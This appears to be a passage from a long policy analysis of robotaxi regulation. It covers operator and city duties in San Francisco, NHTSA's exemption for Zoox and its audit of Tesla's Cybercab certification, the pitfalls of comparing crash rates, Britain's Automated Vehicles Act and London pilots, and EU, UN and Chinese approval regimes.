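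Passengers can also endanger others, for example by opening a door in front of a cyclist. A taxi driver may glance in the mirror and tell the passenger to wait. A robotaxi could use its sensors to give the same warning, but the warning would come too late if the car checked only the few metres beside it, because a cyclist at 15 mph covers about 20 metres in three seconds. Holding the door shut would be more effective than a warning but could trap someone who needs to escape a fire, so the passenger must be able to override the lock.

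### Who should own which problem

An operator should be responsible for the problems that its design and staffing create. It chooses how often its cars ask for help, how many agents answer, and how much charge a car must have before it drives into a crowd. It should also retrieve its own cars. At the March hearing, Waymo and the city agreed that first responders were doing too much of this work. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, objected to crews becoming "default roadside assistance". Smith calls their help a subsidy to the companies. Billing the operator for each rescue would end the subsidy and give the operator a reason to hire more people.

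San Francisco should be responsible for what only the city can coordinate, such as a traffic plan for the fireworks, prompt notice of closures, and safe places to stop where passengers don't have to open a door into a bike lane. If it sends closure notices late or in a form that software can't use, it shares the blame when cars drive into closed streets.

Operators can't be left to manage congestion themselves, because a company that kept fewer empty cars downtown would have longer waits than its rivals. Each has a reason to add more cars, even if all of them end up stuck in the same traffic. A city can weigh shorter waits for taxis against slower buses, but Lurie has little power over robotaxis because the state regulates them. California could keep control of vehicle safety and still let cities charge for empty miles or limit pick-ups on a few crowded streets.

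The city and Waymo have to share responsibility for emergencies, and the city can't plan its part without knowing what Waymo can do. SFCTA is working with neighbouring Contra Costa County's transportation authority to use a federal grant for joint emergency plans. At the same hearing, Waymo declined to say when it would have enough staff to respond faster in the next emergency.

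## Tesla's Cybercab, Zoox and the United States' federal rules

California decides where and when a robotaxi may drive, but the federal government sets the rules for the car. These rules have caused Waymo little trouble because its cars are adapted from ordinary ones and still have a steering wheel and pedals. Zoox and Tesla have built cars without them. Zoox asked NHTSA to exempt its car from the rules it couldn't meet, while Tesla declared its two-seat Cybercab compliant.

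### What the federal standards test

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) cover equipment and crash protection, including brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags. A manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets every standard that applies, and NHTSA may check afterwards (Xinhua, *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*, 2026).

None of the standards tests how well an automated system drives. A robotaxi could comply with all of them and still drive past every stopped school bus. The lack of a brake pedal, however, might put a robotaxi out of compliance even if it drove perfectly.

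Zoox needed exemptions from parts of eight standards. Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* describes what NHTSA waived:

| Standard | Requirements waived for Zoox |
|---|---|
| 103, defrosting | Windshield defrosters |
| 104, wiping and washing | Windshield wipers |
| 108, lamps | Some lighting rules |
| 111, rear visibility | Mirrors and the view to the rear |
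| 135, brakes | Manual brake controls |
| 201, interior impact | Sun visors |
| 205, glazing | Some limits on windshield abrasion and distortion |
| 208, crash protection | Placement of airbag warning labels |

Most of these requirements help a human driver see out of the car or operate it. The waiver for standard 208 concerns the labels, not the airbags. A robotaxi's cameras and lidar also have to work in the rain, but no federal standard requires the car to keep them clean.

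### Zoox's route to an exemption

Zoox first tried self-certification, the approach Tesla is trying now. It certified its car in 2022, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following year. In a letter to the agency, Zoox maintained that it had certified the car in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards. It also acknowledged NHTSA's position that hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors are required even in a car driven only by software.

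The investigation ended in a compromise. On 4 August 2025, NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption to demonstrate its cars, on the condition that Zoox removed or covered every statement that the cars met all the standards. The exemption didn't allow Zoox to charge fares.

Zoox applied for a commercial exemption later that month. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) sets out the legal test. Zoox had to show that complying with the standards would prevent it from selling a car at least as safe overall as a compliant one. NHTSA also had to find that the exemption served the public interest and the aims of federal vehicle-safety law. Zoox submitted nine appendices and answered further questions, but the public versions are partly redacted.

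NHTSA granted the exemption in July 2026. It runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers up to 2,500 cars a year (NHTSA, 2026). This is the most the law allows, and no commercial robotaxi had received such an exemption before (Sidley, *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Cruise had applied for one for its Origin shuttle but never got it (Levin, *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*).

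Zoox still needs permission from states that require it. It began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August, but to do so in California it would need permits from both the DMV and the CPUC.

### Equal equipment and unproven driving

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the systems in Zoox's car exceed the performance required of a compliant vehicle. He added that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately", according to Carrier Management. Electronic braking can be at least as good as a brake pedal, but that doesn't show that the software will brake for the right things.

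One of Zoox's failures illustrates the difference, since better wipers or mirrors would not have prevented it. A few weeks before the exemption, the company recalled the software on all 105 of its cars after one drove into a fire scene, according to *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* (Tolomia, 2026).

NHTSA used the exemption to impose conditions on the driving as well. According to its summary of the decision, NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can expand as the technology matures. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, keep its remote operators in the United States and publish maps of its service areas. It may not sell the cars to the public.

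The law firm Baker Donelson lists further conditions of Zoox's exemptions in *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. Zoox can't operate in adverse weather or carry an unaccompanied child under eight. It has to tell NHTSA about major software releases and send monthly reports on disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations. If NHTSA identifies an imminent risk, it can order Zoox to stop its whole fleet.

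Waymo has a much larger fleet but faces none of these conditions, because it doesn't need an exemption. NHTSA has closer control over Zoox's driving because Zoox's cars have no pedals. That is an odd reason to scrutinize one fleet more than the other, since both carry passengers without a driver.

### Tesla certifies the Cybercab

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026. It told NHTSA that it had certified the cars as meeting all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

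The dispute is over which federal safety standards are "applicable" to the Cybercab. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says that the agency will examine the process and technical data behind the certification, and how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply. The document doesn't accuse Tesla of a violation or set out Tesla's reasoning.

Suppose a standard requires a foot control for the brakes. It could mean that every car must have the control, or that the requirement exists for human drivers and so doesn't apply to a car that never has one. The second reading makes practical sense, but accepting it would let a manufacturer decide which safety rules still serve a purpose.

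NHTSA's position in the Zoox case suggests Tesla will have difficulty. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, told Reuters that no reasonable interpretation would allow the Cybercab to comply, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, has said that the 2,500-vehicle limit won't apply to the Cybercab. Tesla had not applied for an exemption when the audit began.

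The limit matters more to Tesla than to Zoox because Tesla plans to build far more cars. Texas records showed 449 Cybercabs authorised for driverless operation on 21 October, seven weeks after the launch. Tesla also plans to build a million a year in Germany from 2029, according to Soha, a Vietnamese news site.

Tesla continued to expand after the audit began, starting Cybercab rides in Dallas on 19 November. NHTSA had apparently announced no finding by then. If the agency rejects the certification, Tesla could recall the cars, seek an exemption or go to court. A rule announced in July makes seeking an exemption easier by allowing NHTSA to exempt vehicles built before the exemption takes effect, though the 2,500-vehicle limit would still apply.

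Even a finding in Tesla's favour would not show how well the Cybercab drives, which has to be judged from its record on the road.

### The Standing General Order

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance, in which the software steers and controls speed but a person must supervise it. A crash can be reportable if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the software switched itself off at the last moment.

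An amendment that took effect in June 2025 relaxed the crash-reporting rules, giving companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash. For both automated driving systems and driver assistance, serious crashes include those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, deploy an airbag or involve hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly, and the amendment introduced a threshold of $1,000 in property damage for these reports. Companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a car was towed, but they still have to for an automated driving system.

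The extra time is reasonable, since a company may know little about a crash on the first day. But the different thresholds make comparisons between the two systems misleading. If a driverless car scrapes a gatepost and does $1,500 of damage, the crash goes into the data, but the same crash normally wouldn't if the car had a supervisor at the wheel and its driver assistance on.

Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Outsiders need these items to work out what went wrong and whether a later release corrected it. The order also doesn't require companies to report their mileage, so calculating a crash rate requires mileage figures from another source.

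### Eight Cybercab crashes

Soha counts eight Cybercab crashes in the data that NHTSA published on 16 November 2026. Four involved driverless cars in Austin. All four happened at under 5 mph, in parking lots or at tight junctions, and nobody was hurt.

The other four happened in September and involved test Cybercabs with steering wheels. In each car, a person was supervising the driver-assistance software. One of the cars hit another vehicle at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia. Tesla redacted the written account in all four reports.

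Soha concludes that high speeds are the biggest technical obstacle for Tesla's programme, but the data are weak evidence for that. Minor crashes under supervision normally don't have to be reported, so the reported supervised crashes will look more severe even if the software drives equally well with and without a supervisor. The driverless cars also operated on city streets, where a 53 mph crash is unlikely. Without the written accounts, outsiders can't tell whether the Cybercab in Philadelphia caused the crash or the supervisor had already taken over.

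The four driverless crashes don't give a crash rate because the crash reports don't include mileage. If the Cybercabs had driven 400,000 miles without a supervisor, the rate would be 10 crashes per million miles, about what Jang's pricing study found for Waymo in Austin. If they had driven only 100,000 miles, it would be 40 per million, about four times Waymo's rate.

### Four kinds of Tesla miles

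Tesla's cars also drive under several kinds of supervision, and each kind of mile measures something different.

| Who is in the car | Who can prevent a crash | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers only, or nobody | The software, with remote help | Driverless robotaxis in Texas and Florida |
| An employee in the passenger seat | The software, or the employee by stopping the car | Austin from June 2025; some cars ran without the employee from January 2026 |
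| A safety driver at the wheel | The software or the driver | San Francisco Bay Area |
| The car's owner at the wheel | The software or the owner | Private Teslas with driver assistance, which are not robotaxis |

Only the first row can be compared with Waymo's rider-only miles. In the other rows, a person may prevent a crash that the software would have caused, so the crash total can make the software look safer than it is. Counts of crashes and miles alone can't correct for this. Waymo tries to do so by simulating test-driver takeovers.

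Combining driverless and supervised miles can hide a high driverless crash rate. Suppose a fleet has 6 crashes in 3 million driverless miles and 1 crash in 7 million supervised miles. The combined rate is 0.7 crashes per million miles, but the driverless rate is 2, nearly three times as high. Tesla's total of 10 million "autonomous" miles doesn't separate the two, so it could hide the same kind of difference.

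The comparison can also be unfair to Tesla. In January 2026, the news site Electrek estimated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about once every 55,000 miles, and compared this with once every 200,000 miles for human drivers, including crashes that nobody reports to the police. But federal reports include many trivial contacts. By the same method, Waymo's reported crashes in Austin come to about one every 99,000 miles. That would make Waymo look about twice as bad as human drivers, although it has far fewer injury crashes than they do.

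Tesla's 3.1 million driverless miles are the right kind of evidence, but they are too few to judge much about serious crashes. Waymo uses a human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, which works out to about 0.65 over that distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would therefore have no serious crashes about half the time.

Injury crashes are common enough to be more informative, but the result would depend on the benchmark. Suppose Tesla had four injury crashes in those miles, all driven in Austin. Under Waymo's benchmark for the city, human drivers would have 10, which would put Tesla 60 percent below them. Under the insurers' benchmark, corrected for unreported crashes, they would have about 6.5, which would put Tesla 38 percent below. Neither benchmark reflects the streets where Tesla's cars drive.

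A proper comparison would need Tesla's driverless miles by city and road type, every injury crash in those miles, and a benchmark for human drivers in the same places. Tesla already has the first two. With all three, an outside body such as IIHS could make the comparison for Tesla, as it did for Waymo.

### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA has begun removing the requirements that led Zoox to seek an exemption. The agency said in its July 2026 announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, that it has proposed changes to the standards for transmission shifting, defrosting and wiping, tire placards and brakes. It also intends to revise the standards for controls and displays, lighting, mirrors, stability control, sun visors and warning labels. The existing standards remain in force until NHTSA finishes revising them, so these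 plans don't settle whether the Cybercabs already on the road complied when Tesla built them.

NHTSA is also working on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. It is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE to gather data for them. Morrison expects the first standards before the Trump administration ends in January 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *No driver, not even a steering wheel*. A three-year project begun in July 2026 would finish about six months after that.

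These standards are hard to write because the law requires them to be objective. Unlike a requirement to drive carefully near a school, a test in which a dummy steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph gives a clear result, and any laboratory can repeat it. But a developer can tune its software to pass a fixed test, so a standard precise enough to enforce may not cover the unfamiliar situations in which robotaxis have done badly.

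Once the equipment standards no longer assume a human driver, NHTSA expects that companies may not need individual exemptions. A company in Zoox's position could then launch without agreeing to monthly reports, limits on driving in bad weather or a federal power to stop the fleet. If NHTSA hasn't finished the performance standards by then, it will have given up its strongest means of supervising these cars before it has a replacement.

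None of the actions announced in July would require a safety case. NHTSA is updating its guidance for the first time since 2017, and the new version will cover safety management, remote assistance, interactions with emergency crews and behaviour after a crash. These are the right subjects, but guidance isn't binding. The July actions don't include AV STEP, a voluntary programme the agency proposed in January 2025, with independent assessments of how companies manage safety.

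The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require companies to prepare a safety case and raise the limit on exempt vehicles from 2,500 a year to 90,000. The limit was still 2,500 in August. Requiring a safety case would be an improvement, though Waymo already has one and its cars still drove into closed lanes. How much the requirement helped would depend largely on whether NHTSA had the staff to examine the evidence and the power to reject it.

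### Recalls or approval before launch

The American system lets a company launch first and relies on NHTSA to act if a defect appears. This has advantages for robotaxis, because a company can send an urgent fix to its whole fleet within days, without waiting for approval. Approval before launch would also miss some rare faults, however long it took. If robotaxis prevent most of the injuries that human drivers would cause, delaying their approval by a year means that people die in crashes that robotaxis would have avoided.

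But a recall can happen only after somebody notices a defect, and its remedy may not work the first time, as Waymo's recalls over school buses and work zones showed. Children and road workers remain at risk until a remedy works.

Self-certification is also weaker for driving than for equipment. When a company certifies its brakes, it vouches for a result that NHTSA can check by testing the car. The company makes no equivalent promise about driving, because no federal standard covers it. With ordinary cars, states test the driver separately, but a robotaxi has no human driver to test. Those who defend self-certification by citing its long record with ordinary cars overlook this difference.

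Some other countries require approval before launch. The case for requiring it is strongest for situations that occur in every city, such as stopped school buses, closed lanes and emergency scenes. A regulator could test several hundred encounters of each kind before launch, and again when a software update changes how the car handles them, without approving every update. The regulator would still need crash reports and recalls for faults that nobody thought to test for.

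Zoox's exemption already combines the two approaches. NHTSA examined the car's equipment before paid service began, authorises operation in stages and can withdraw permission if the driving proves unsafe. The same terms could apply to any company that removes the driver, whether or not its cars have a steering wheel. They would be much harder to enforce on a fleet of thousands than on Zoox's 105 cars, and NHTSA would need many more people who can judge the evidence.

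## Britain's careful and competent driver standard and other approvals before launch

Britain is setting up the kind of driving approval that US federal law lacks. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must decide whether a car can drive itself safely and legally before anyone may use it without a driver. Ministers intend to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Its rules on passenger permits took effect on 15 May 2026 so that companies could run small pilots before then.

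### The standard in the Act

The Act defines "safely" as driving to an acceptably safe standard and "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of a traffic infraction. Neither definition specifies what is acceptable. The transport secretary therefore has to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without these cars.

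The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on a draft of the statement, describes three standards considered earlier by the Law Commissions, which review the law and propose reforms. A car would have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Respondents to the Commissions' consultation agreed only that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general.

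The department's draft sets the minimum level at "equivalent" to careful and competent drivers. The department treats this as a higher standard than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or skilled but careless.

### One school street under three standards

Suppose a robotaxi passes a line of parked cars outside a British school at the 20 mph limit, and a child steps out 8 metres ahead. The table compares the robotaxi with two human drivers. The speeds and response times are invented, and every car brakes at 7 m/s².

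| | Speed | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 20 mph | 1.5 s | Hits the child at 20 mph |
| Robotaxi | 20 mph | 0.5 s | Hits the child at about 12 mph |
| Careful and competent driver | 12 mph | 1 s | Stops after 7.4 m |

The robotaxi does much better than the average driver, hitting the child with less than 40 percent of the energy. Although it responds fastest and stays within the speed limit, it does worse than the careful driver, who had slowed down before there was anything to react to.

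Waymo's test is the absence of unreasonable risk, which doesn't compare the car with any driver. An assessor would estimate how often a child steps out that close and how serious the injury would be, then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a child stepped out that close once in ten million passes, one assessor might accept 20 mph, while another might reject it because slowing to 12 mph would add only about seven seconds on a 100-metre street.

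This test can also be stricter than a comparison with human drivers. If a cheap roof sensor could see over parked cars, leaving it out might be an unreasonable risk, even though no human driver can see over them.

The department suggests that one operator's model of an "ideal human driver" may resemble a careful and competent driver under some definitions. If the department means Waymo's NIEON model, the resemblance is weak on this street, because NIEON copies the robotaxi's speed. The robotaxi could therefore match NIEON without slowing for the school.

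### Ten principles and how much they bind

The draft has ten principles. Cars should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, keep control, anticipate hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions, and behave predictably. They should improve safety for everyone, without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. They should take particular care around vulnerable road users and respond safely to emergency services. They should stay within their design limits and suit the territory where they drive.

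Several of these principles cover failures that Waymo's cars have had in the United States. The first includes temporary restrictions at roadworks, and the eighth includes instructions from police. The principle on risk to particular groups addresses part of Koopman's objection to overall averages, because a fleet couldn't make up for hitting more cyclists by hitting fewer cars.

The statement guides the transport secretary's decision but doesn't settle it. The Act requires "particular regard" to the principles, so a car that does poorly on one doesn't automatically fail. This resembles the way Waymo's board weighs twelve results together more than it resembles Koopman's list of constraints. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The department still planned a separate consultation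 on the authorisation process, including how it would apply the self-driving test.

That process matters as much as the wording of the principles, because authorising a car once would not have prevented Waymo's school bus fault, which an ordinary software release introduced. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted major changes to require a new authorisation. The draft leaves software updates to other parts of the regime, such as conditions attached to the authorisation.

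### Is the standard too vague to measure?

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a companion paper with the same main title, summarises the 80 responses to the call for evidence. A small number of respondents argued that "careful and competent" isn't objective and means different things to different people. They added that case law gives no absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving, so it can't give one for careful driving either.

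British courts regularly apply a test with almost the same wording as the careful and competent driver standard. Driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and magistrates decide this without a numerical threshold. But they judge a single event after it has happened, while the transport secretary has to judge in advance how a car will behave in situations that nobody has listed.

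The Department for Transport applies this standard by testing behaviour. In six workshops, members of the public found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous but could readily describe what such a driver does, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed. Two government agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping systems, which would be compared with a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

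The Dutch idea could make the British standard measurable. An agency could ask 20 examiners to drive past the same parked cars outside the same school. If they all drove at between 10 and 15 mph, a robotaxi that drove at 20 mph would be outside the range of careful driving, however quickly it could react. Someone would still have to decide how much a car's driving may differ from the examiners', but that is a narrower question than what "careful" means.

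A standard for behaviour also needs an acceptable failure rate, which the draft doesn't give. Suppose a car mishandles one emergency scene in 200. It would get through a test of 50 scenes without a mistake 78 percent of the time, since 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78. An examiner can pass a human learner after a short drive because people who cope with one fire engine usually cope with the next. Software that handles one may still fail at the next, and a fault in it affects every car in the fleet. Some respondents similarly said that automated cars vary less than people and so could be consistently wrong.

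Other respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this because early fleets will be too small for statistically significant results, some local collision records are unreliable, and no collision rate is available when a vehicle is authorised.

These are good reasons not to use a crash rate as a test for approval before launch, but they are less convincing for monitoring cars already in service. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 150 miles a day would cover about 5.5 million miles a year. At the crash rates Waymo uses for human drivers in American cities, people driving that distance would have about one serious crash and about 21 injury crashes. A year without a serious crash would therefore prove little, but a fleet with only four injury crashes would be clearly better than human drivers, and one with 40 clearly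 worse.

Such a count would test the Act's second aim, safer roads overall, because the available crash rates for human drivers describe average drivers. It couldn't test the first aim, because nobody has a crash rate for careful drivers alone. The draft's tenth principle makes this harder by asking for comparisons with British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. The department could reasonably use behaviour tests for the first aim and publish a number for the second.

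Some respondents thought the standard was too low, since machines don't get tired and the public expects more of them. The department replied that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that many of the behaviours people proposed were already part of careful and competent driving. It also worried that a higher standard would go beyond the planned United Nations rules and delay deployment. The strength of the argument about delay depends on the evidence that earlier deployment would save lives in Britain, and for that the department relies mostly on Waymo's American record.

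Several respondents also criticised "absence of unreasonable risk" as too vague to apply, and noted that it might conflict with the Act's wording about acceptable safety. Using that phrase instead would therefore not end the argument.

### Who answers for a crash

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer liable for an accident that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. An injured pedestrian can claim from the insurer without working out whether the sensors, the software or the map was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

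The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026) describes two regulated roles that the 2024 Act adds. An authorised self-driving entity, probably the developer or manufacturer, must ensure the car keeps meeting the self-driving standard. A no-user-in-charge operator detects and responds to problems on trips with nobody responsible in the driving seat. One company may hold both roles. Passengers are not responsible for how the car behaves.

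Under this division, the developer would be responsible for a car that drove into a closed lane, and the operator for a fleet that stalled because it lacked remote agents. The Austin school bus case would involve both, since a remote agent gave the wrong answer and the software acted on it. If separate firms held the two roles, regulators could find it hard to hold either one responsible for that kind of failure.

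The Act also requires companies to disclose safety data, with criminal penalties if they don't, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on safety*. The transport secretary must publish a yearly report on how the national fleet performs, and independent inspectors will be able to investigate incidents. Many respondents wanted companies to report near misses as well as collisions. Those reports would help because a near miss outside a school can reveal a problem before a child is hurt. The government hasn't yet decided what companies must report.

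### Permission to carry passengers

A car that can legally drive itself doesn't automatically get to work as a taxi. In the pilot period, a company needs approval from several bodies:

1. The Vehicle Certification Agency assesses whether the car can drive itself. If it can, the car goes on a list kept under the 2018 Act, possibly with limits on streets or weather.
2. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) examines the company's application for a passenger permit and consults the police, other emergency services and affected traffic authorities.
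3. For a taxi-like service, the DVSA asks the local taxi licensing authority for consent. In London this is Transport for London (TfL).
4. If TfL consents, the DVSA decides whether to grant the permit.

The 2018 Act requires only that a listed car can safely drive itself in some circumstances. It doesn't mention careful and competent drivers, so a pilot could in principle start before the government has finished the statement meant to define safe driving.

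TfL has six weeks to answer. If it doesn't reply, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. If it refuses with reasons, the DVSA can't grant the permit. San Francisco has no comparable power and could only ask a state agency to reject Waymo's application.

The Act doesn't list the grounds on which TfL may refuse. The department's guidance suggests grounds based on local transport policy, pick-up points and what the cars do between trips, including driving around empty. It says TfL doesn't need to assess how well the car drives, because the national agencies do that. In Connick (2026), *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, an official at the department explains that a national permit keeps safety standards consistent and that existing taxi licences are poorly suited to driverless cars.

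Transport for London (TfL) may find it hard to separate congestion from safety, because a car that hesitates at a junction affects both. London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) calls for TfL to get the power to license robotaxi services and doubts that American safety evidence applies to London's streets. The industry body techUK answered that local consent works best when it follows the national framework. The committee's doubt is reasonable, but nobody can collect local evidence until some driverless cars have driven in London. A small pilot with strict limits on streets and hours would be one way to get it.

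The accessibility rules are weaker than the consent rule. Before granting a permit, the government must consider whether doing so would improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled passengers. The permit holder must then publish reports on how it serves these passengers and how it safeguards passengers generally. These sections don't require wheelchair-accessible cars, and the committee found that the cars on trial in London weren't accessible.

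A ramp would solve only part of the accessibility problem. Government research identified 66 things that drivers do for passengers and found that 21 of them would be difficult without a driver or attendant on board. Ordinary taxi and minicab law doesn't apply to a service with a permit, so the permit's conditions have to replace any protection that law gave. The DVSA could require a minimum number of accessible cars as a condition, and it will learn little about disabled passengers from a pilot that has none.

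Permits can last up to five years, but the first ones will run for about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*.

### London's pilots and Waymo's delay

Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, with a driver in every car. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, counts 12 cars. Transport for London had approved up to 15 for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee.

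The companies used ordinary private hire licences instead of the new permit. Those licences require a driver who stays ready to intervene and remains legally responsible throughout the trip (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The service can show how Wayve's software handles London traffic under supervision. Its crash record won't be comparable with Waymo's driverless record because, as with Tesla's supervised miles, a driver can intervene.

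Waymo has been testing in London with safety drivers. In January it planned to start a fully driverless service by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Independent's *Waymo announces ambitious timeline for London launch of its driverless taxis*. On 20 October it still aimed to launch in 2026, according to CNA's *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Madrid next year*. By late November, Auto Express no longer expected a launch before 2027, because Waymo had no DVSA permit and TfL had not published its guidelines for consent.

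Anonymous sources in the *Financial Times* had blamed TfL, but Kersley says the causes are more complex and also mentions the limits of the technology. TfL's missing guidelines can't be the whole explanation, because a national agency is responsible for the first stage of the permit process, the vehicle assessment, and no operator in London had completed that stage by early September, according to Popa.

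The law doesn't require TfL to publish guidelines before a company applies. Once the DVSA asked for consent, the six-week period would start whether or not TfL was ready. But a company that applied without knowing TfL's criteria would risk a refusal, and the Act gives it no specific right of appeal. The operators were probably sensible to wait, so TfL's delay may still have slowed them down.

The California freeway order came too late to have caused these problems, but it may still affect what British officials ask for. The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, met Waymo in the United States the week after the order became public and discussed the London trials, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*. A motorway ban would matter little to a service in central London, but roadworks are common on ordinary streets there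 too.

### A United Nations rule for the whole vehicle

Britain expects to rely partly on a United Nations regulation on automated driving systems. Countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation generally accept one another's approvals, so a manufacturer needn't repeat every test in each country. The automated driving regulation was still a draft on 17 June 2026, when the Department for Transport expected it to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

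The draft combines the two standards that British respondents argued over. It asks for safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver, and the manufacturer also has to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The evidence has three main parts:

- a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence
- an evaluation of the manufacturer's test methods, including its simulations
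- a safety management system, which covers how the company monitors its cars in service and reports on their performance

An approval authority would examine all of this before the cars went on sale, so the main difference from Waymo's own safety case is who makes the final judgement. TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's processes, while an authority under the UN rules could refuse approval if the evidence was weak. The authority would need engineers who can find such weaknesses. The manufacturer would still write the safety case and run most of the tests. Some British respondents objected to this reliance and wanted more independent scrutiny.

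Several companies and trade groups asked Britain to add nothing to the UN requirements. That would avoid duplicate paperwork, but a general regulation can't cover every local sign, junction or habit. Britain's tenth principle, that vehicles should suit the territory where they operate, is a modest addition worth keeping.

### Europe's yearly limit and China's city permits

The European Union has had its own approval for fully automated vehicles since 2022, under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. A national authority checks the manufacturer's safety concept, tests and safety management before it approves a type of vehicle. As adopted, the regulation allows only small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of each type a year across the EU. Each member state still decides where the cars may operate.

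The limit slows the spread of a faulty design but doesn't make any one car safer. It is also strict for a large operator, since 1,500 cars is well under half of Waymo's American fleet.

The regulation also suggests an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation, the kind of number Britain declined to set. At an average of 20 mph, that is one death per 200 million miles. To demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence from driving alone, a fleet would need to cover about 600 million miles without a death, more than twice Waymo's total through June 2026. A manufacturer seeking its first approval has to argue from tests and models instead, so the figure is useful as a design target but supports the British government's doubts about making such a number a condition of approval.

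Companies can also start under national testing rules. Waymo plans to launch in Madrid in 2027 under the Spanish traffic agency's testing framework, according to CNA.

In China, cities have taken the lead in approving robotaxis. A company typically begins on designated roads with a person at the wheel, then applies to remove that person, carry passengers and charge fares. The city can add districts as the company gains experience. Under Shenzhen's rules, in force since August 2022, the owner or manager of a driverless car is liable for a crash in which the car is at fault, but can recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. Britain has a similar arrangement, except that the insurer is liable instead of the owner or manager.

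City permits produce evidence from the streets where the cars will work, as London's committee wants. But a company has to satisfy each city separately, and a city that hopes to attract the industry may be tempted to require less. China's industry ministry has been preparing mandatory national safety requirements for automated driving systems. These would set a minimum for every city, while local officials could still decide which streets to open and when.
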